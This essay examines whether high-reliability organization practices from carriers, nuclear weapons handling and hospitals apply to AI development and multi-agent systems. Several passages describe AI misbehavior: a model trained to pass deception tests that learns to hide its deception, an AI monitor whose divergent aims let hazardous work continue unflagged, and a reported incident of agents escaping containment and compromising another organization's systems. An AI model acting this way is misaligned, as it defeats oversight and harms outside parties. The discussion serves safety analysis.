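One way to increase reliability is to have several AI systems do the same work and compare their answers. Researchers have recently begun to use ideas from the study of human organizations to organize groups of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes such a design and matches its features to the five practices of high-reliability organizations, citing Weick and Sutcliffe.

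| Practice | In a human organization | In the multi-agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | People report their mistakes and study near misses | The design assumes that errors will happen and provides for detection and recovery |
| Reluctance to simplify interpretations | People with different backgrounds keep several explanations open | The software splits tasks up to expose the ways they could fail |
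| Sensitivity to operations | A small group keeps track of what the whole system is doing | A component tracks the state of the work |
| Commitment to resilience | Teams practice improvising | The software changes scale when it detects an anomaly |
| Deference to expertise | Authority passes to whoever knows most | The software combines several agents' answers |

Some of these matches are loose. Combining agents' answers gives weight to all of them, whereas deference to expertise lets one person who understands the problem overrule everyone else. Combining answers is closer to Dietterich's advice to use diverse models, and it works only if the agents make different mistakes. Suppose that three agents each err 5 percent of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7 percent of the time. If the agents are copies of one model and tend to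 make the same mistakes, the majority may be wrong nearly 5 percent of the time, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) argues more cautiously, and with good reason, that groups of AI agents need organizational principles suited to their behavior, which differs from that of human workers. Some HRO practices work because of how people behave. The Navy commends people who report mistakes, but an AI agent has no career to protect. The Navy's constant turnover also brings in people with fresh views, which another copy of the same model will not provide.

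The rule that anyone may stop the work also needs changing. Critch and Krueger pointed out that a shutdown procedure may be safe for each agent in a group but dangerous when all of them use it at once, just as a hospital can manage when one doctor is out sick but not when all of them are. Stopping only some of the agents can also be dangerous, as when air traffic controllers stop work but a pilot takes off as usual.

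Dietterich wanted AI systems to incorporate the five practices, so this work takes up part of his first lesson. But his condition for using AI in high-risk settings applies to the people and the machines together. A hospital could buy software that followed all five practices and still have nobody on duty who understood its warnings or had the authority to switch it off. *The Six Sigma Agent* acknowledges part of this problem, describing human oversight as essential and warning that high reliability may lead people to rely on the software too much.

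## Does high reliability carry over to today's AI?

Software that imitates the five practices can help only if the practices work. Researchers still disagree about whether the practices are what keeps aircraft carriers safe. Even if they are, it is unclear whether they suit a technology that changes as quickly as AI, or companies that compete as hard as AI developers do.

### Do the practices prevent accidents?

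The Berkeley group studied successful organizations, so it could not tell whether unsuccessful ones behaved differently. Suppose a hundred organizations follow all five practices and ten of them go twenty years without a disaster. Someone who visits only those ten will see that they all follow the practices and may credit the practices for their safety, even though the other ninety followed them too.

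The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), tested HRO theory against Perrow's by studying how the US military handled nuclear weapons. This should have been an easy case for HRO theory, because everyone had a very strong reason to avoid an accident, money was plentiful, and the crews were highly trained and disciplined. Yet Sagan found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives. On October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what he took for an intruder climbing a fence but was actually a bear. This set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their aircraft thinking that war might have begun. An official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators picked up a satellite near Cuba just as someone loaded a test tape that simulated a Soviet attack,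 and they reported that an attack was under way.

Sagan thought that common sense, the restraint of Soviet pilots and luck had prevented war more than the system had. A supporter of HRO theory could reply that no accidental nuclear war has happened, and that driving onto a runway to stop a launch is the kind of initiative the theory recommends. Near misses rarely settle the argument, because in each one some defenses failed and something else prevented disaster. But Sagan's cases count against the strong claim that good organization can prevent accidents altogether.

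Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, questioned whether HROs are a meaningful category. Karlene Roberts had counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. But a hazardous plant could arguably fail at any second, or 86,400 times a day, so it could have a fatal accident every day and still qualify. Dulac and colleagues wanted researchers to compare accident rates for a given activity over a given period. By that measure, they wrote, carrier landings are more dangerous than many other high-risk activities. The *Enterprise*'s million arresting-gear settings are evidence about only one cause of accidents.

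They also argued that the organizations in the HRO studies did not face the problem Perrow had described. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a plane. Both systems are loosely coupled by design, and HRO researchers themselves wrote that the people running them know "almost everything technical about what they are doing". The space shuttle, by contrast, had just over 4,000 critical components, and at any time NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force that let the shuttle fly with unresolved problems. AI developers cannot fully explain how their models work, so their position is much closer to NASA's than to the Navy's.

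Dulac and colleagues' other complaint was that HRO theory confuses reliability with safety. The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its parts worked as specified. Its legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, and the software, as designed, treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. Leveson later pointed out in *Safety-III* that a gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded mall. A language model can likewise give the same accurate answer every time, and that answer may be harmless with one user and dangerous with another.

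Still, Dulac and colleagues thought that other organizations should copy much of the carriers' safety culture. Leveson also has a rival method to defend, and she credits systems engineering for the steep fall in aviation accidents. Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, cite commercial aviation as a model of high reliability. If aviation's record fits both theories, it can't be used to choose between them.

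### The evidence from hospitals

Hospitals are a better test, because many have deliberately adopted HRO practices and researchers can compare them with their own past or with other hospitals. When Chassin and Loeb reviewed the field, they knew of no hospital that had achieved consistent excellence throughout.

Some AI safety researchers learned of a more dramatic result from Raymond Arnold's forum post *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), which described a hospital program in which serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. Arnold found this hard to believe. The study appears to be *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system* (Cropper, Harb and colleagues, 2018), from Genesis Health System in Iowa. The program had seven parts, including safety huddles, safety coaches, staff education and recognition for people who caught errors. Risk specialists,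 a safety officer and the chief medical officer investigated unusual events, and the researchers plotted the serious ones over time.

Cropper and colleagues reported a steady drop in serious events and concluded that the program had probably worked. But their abstract gives no event counts and mentions no comparison group, so other changes in medicine during those nine years could explain some of the improvement. Four of the five researchers worked for Genesis. The definition of a serious event also left room for judgment, since it required a departure from the "standard of care" that caused more than minor temporary harm. Nurses usually filed reports on behalf of doctors, who had no formal training in reporting. A hospital aiming for zero serious events can lower its count by preventing harm, but also by classifying events more leniently or failing to hear about them.

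Yale New Haven Hospital reported an 80 percent drop in serious safety events after it began its own program in 2014, but the figure comes from the hospital's bulletin, *YNHH achieves major milestone on HRO journey*.

*The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) used a survey to compare 25 children's hospitals and found less evidence of a benefit. Serious harm was significantly less common in hospitals with higher scores for safety culture (odds ratio 0.63). The overall high-reliability score had no significant link with harm (odds ratio 0.91, 95 percent confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05), but the interval is wide enough that the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The link with safety culture could also run the other way, if people rate their hospital's culture more highly when its patients do well.

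The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, piloted its own high-reliability program at one medical center from 2016 to 2018. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022), the paper on that pilot, noted that there was no consensus on the direct effect of adopting high-reliability principles.

The number of reported events can also stay the same when safety improves. If a hospital has 90 serious events a year and staff report half of them, it records 45. If HRO practices cut the true number to 60 and lead staff to report three quarters of them, it still records 45. The evidence therefore does not show that the practices fail in hospitals, or how much harm they prevent.

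### Safety as a control problem

Dietterich has since moved closer to Leveson's view. In a 2025 talk, *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, he adopted her idea that safety is a control problem. Just as a thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady when the weather changes, a safety controller keeps a system safe through disturbances such as a budget cut, a loss of staff or a situation that nobody foresaw. The controller consists of the organizations that build, operate and maintain the system, along with regulators and elected officials. This is much broader than his 2018 question of whether the organization using an AI system was highly reliable. On the newer view, a careful hospital could still be unsafe because of a careless developer or a weak regulator.

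Dietterich kept two measures from HRO research, the numbers of anomalies and near misses detected, because both can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. Some near misses are easy to record. Engineers can put a safety margin around a known hazard and install sensors that register when a car enters that margin.

Some near misses leave no trace. Suppose a self-driving car must stay at least two meters from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, and the car records that it kept its distance and that there was no problem. To recognize the near miss, it would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved. Dietterich considered methods for detecting anomalies mature by 2025, though none can guarantee to catch everything new. He said AI still needed methods for detecting near misses of this kind.

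Near misses can also be hard to find in a chatbot's logs. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse notices the mistake and ignores the advice, the log may look like that of any other conversation. As with hospital reports, a rise in recorded near misses can mean that the system has become more dangerous or that people have become better at noticing mistakes.

General-purpose AI creates more basic difficulties. Safety engineers normally start with an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work safely. They divide it into scenarios, estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, and design the system to meet an acceptable level of risk. Dietterich's example of such a level was one death per 100 million hours for a truck driving on a freeway. A general-purpose model has no such domain unless someone builds it into a narrow product,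 and its possible harms are wide-ranging. The technology also changes so often that a safety assessment can soon be out of date. Dietterich also described the controller as poorly developed, citing the organizations that manage these systems after release, the regulatory frameworks and competition between countries.

Rapid change is a particular problem for HRO practices. An experienced sailor can hear that something is wrong because carrier operations have changed slowly over decades, but staff at an AI company may have only months to learn what is normal for a model before a new one replaces it. Dietterich's partial answer, taken from the safety researcher David Woods, was to keep the design process "on standby" so engineers can resume it whenever a system needs to adapt.

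His original condition fits narrow uses better. A hospital that uses a language model only to draft discharge letters can define the task, collect near misses and go back to writing letters by hand. The model's developer, whose customers may use it for thousands of other purposes, cannot do the same for all of them.

### Can anyone specify what the AI should do?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, goes further in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thought AI researchers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields and write specifications hundreds of pages long.

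Byrnes explains that engineers can build something that works the first time because they know exactly what it should do in every situation that matters. They also understand it well enough to predict its test results numerically, so when a measurement surprises them, they know they have left something out. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. Telling it only what to avoid, such as breaking the law, does not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to guarantee that it would obey.

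The argument is weaker for today's chatbots. One reader replied that AI companies already write long specifications for these chatbots, and another suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes answered that this was like testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain.

He still thought developers should use high-reliability engineering. He called its practices the "bare minimum" for AI that could seize power irreversibly, because people would get no second chance. But these practices developed in organizations that get many chances. Arnold observed that aircraft carriers and hospitals attempt roughly the same thing repeatedly and usually find out quickly when they have made a mistake. He suspected that the people who design new aircraft would be a better model for AI researchers than the people who land them.

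A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer raised a different problem in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tire, which a driver soon notices, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare, which the driver may not discover until it is needed. AI developers test whether a model will deceive people when it has a reason to. If they then train the model to pass those tests, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn to recognize the tests and hide its deception. In the second case, training has turned an evident failure into a hidden one. The company would record fewer anomalies and, if it relied on Dietterich's measures, would think it was becoming safer.

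The engineer also noted that mature industries estimate the risk that remains after all their precautions. A well-run refinery will accept, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a given hazard kills one person. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a comparable figure. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a company meets Dietterich's standard of very low accident rates.

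### An AI system with the power to stop work

Dietterich proposes that AI should be able to halt a team's work, which assumes that the AI shares the team's goals, as sailors on a flight deck do. Dulac and colleagues pointed out that the sailors' power is also narrow, since a junior sailor may abort a landing but not order one. An AI monitor could have the same limit.

That would reduce the damage from a mistaken stop, but a monitor can also do harm by failing to give a warning. If its aims differ from the team's, or if it has learned to produce whatever its evaluators approve of, it could let hazardous work continue while everyone takes the lack of a warning as a sign of safety. Like the spare tire, it might fail without anyone noticing until an emergency.

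Developers cannot assume that AI systems will stay within the limits set for them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. AI agents still under evaluation combined several security flaws to escape containment and compromised another organization's working systems. The incident shows that a team needs evidence that an AI monitor shares its aims, though it does not show that such a monitor would work against the team.

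Extra monitors may share the same fault, as copies of one model do. A Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. Teams should therefore stage failures to see whether an AI monitor reports them, and keep a way of stopping work that does not depend on the monitor. In the announcement of a related talk, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich asked whether AI could help people detect new hazards and near misses and diagnose and repair faults. He did not mention giving it the power to halt operations.

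### Will companies keep up the practices under competition?

In peacetime, an aircraft carrier's crew can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Putting safety first is harder for an AI company, which may lose customers to a rival if it delays a product.

The most encouraging precedent comes from the software industry, where competitive companies have accepted rules that slow them down. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. For example, a target of 99.9 percent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If a service uses up its budget, engineers can delay new features until it is stable again. Executives can often overrule them, but the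 process is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review.

But an outage hurts the company that causes it, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI system may fall on other people. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure to improve safety has to come from outside, for example from regulators. They also warn that managers cannot install a safety culture the way they would an operating system. In experiments, for instance, appointed devil's advocates have had little effect when everyone knew their dissent was a formality.

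Even a strong safety program cannot protect people if managers in a hurry bypass it. The Navy cut safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine USS *Scorpion* to return it to service sooner, so the submarine did not have the Navy's safety certification when it was lost in 1968.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as routine. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. Eventually, those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe, although the burden of proof should have been on those who wanted to launch.

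They identify four causes: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, organizational divisions that keep warnings from reaching decision-makers, and the weakening of independent oversight. They see all four in AI companies, which release one model after another without catastrophe and largely write and enforce their own safety policies. They compare this self-policing with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing employees did much of the plane's certification work, which the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

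This argument has the opposite weakness to HRO research. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous failures, so their cases cannot show how often organizations under the same pressures avoid disaster. They acknowledge this and add that "consistency is not proof". A company that revises its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. To tell which, Barkett and colleagues propose checking what events the revisions follow. If companies are learning, their policies should change in response to new safety information and their thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If standards are slipping, policies should become more permissive after competitors' moves.

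OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident fits the first HRO practice, preoccupation with failure, because the company published an account of its own agents' misbehavior. But an HRO tries to learn from small failures before they affect anyone outside it, and these agents had already compromised another organization's systems. A published report also cannot show how many near misses a company did not disclose, whether staff had raised concerns earlier, or whether a junior engineer could have stopped the test.

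Internal safety teams can give experts a voice, and outside auditors can challenge a company's preferred explanation of an event. But Kroll and colleagues warn that audits can become rituals that produce documents without reducing risk. Barkett and colleagues want safety teams to be able to delay or halt a release without being overruled by the managers who want to ship it. They also want outside evaluators who do not depend on the company for money or access and who can publish what they find. Hiring a safety team or an auditor does not by itself meet either condition. Stronger evidence would be a case in which a safety team stopped a profitable release and the company held it until the problem was fixed.
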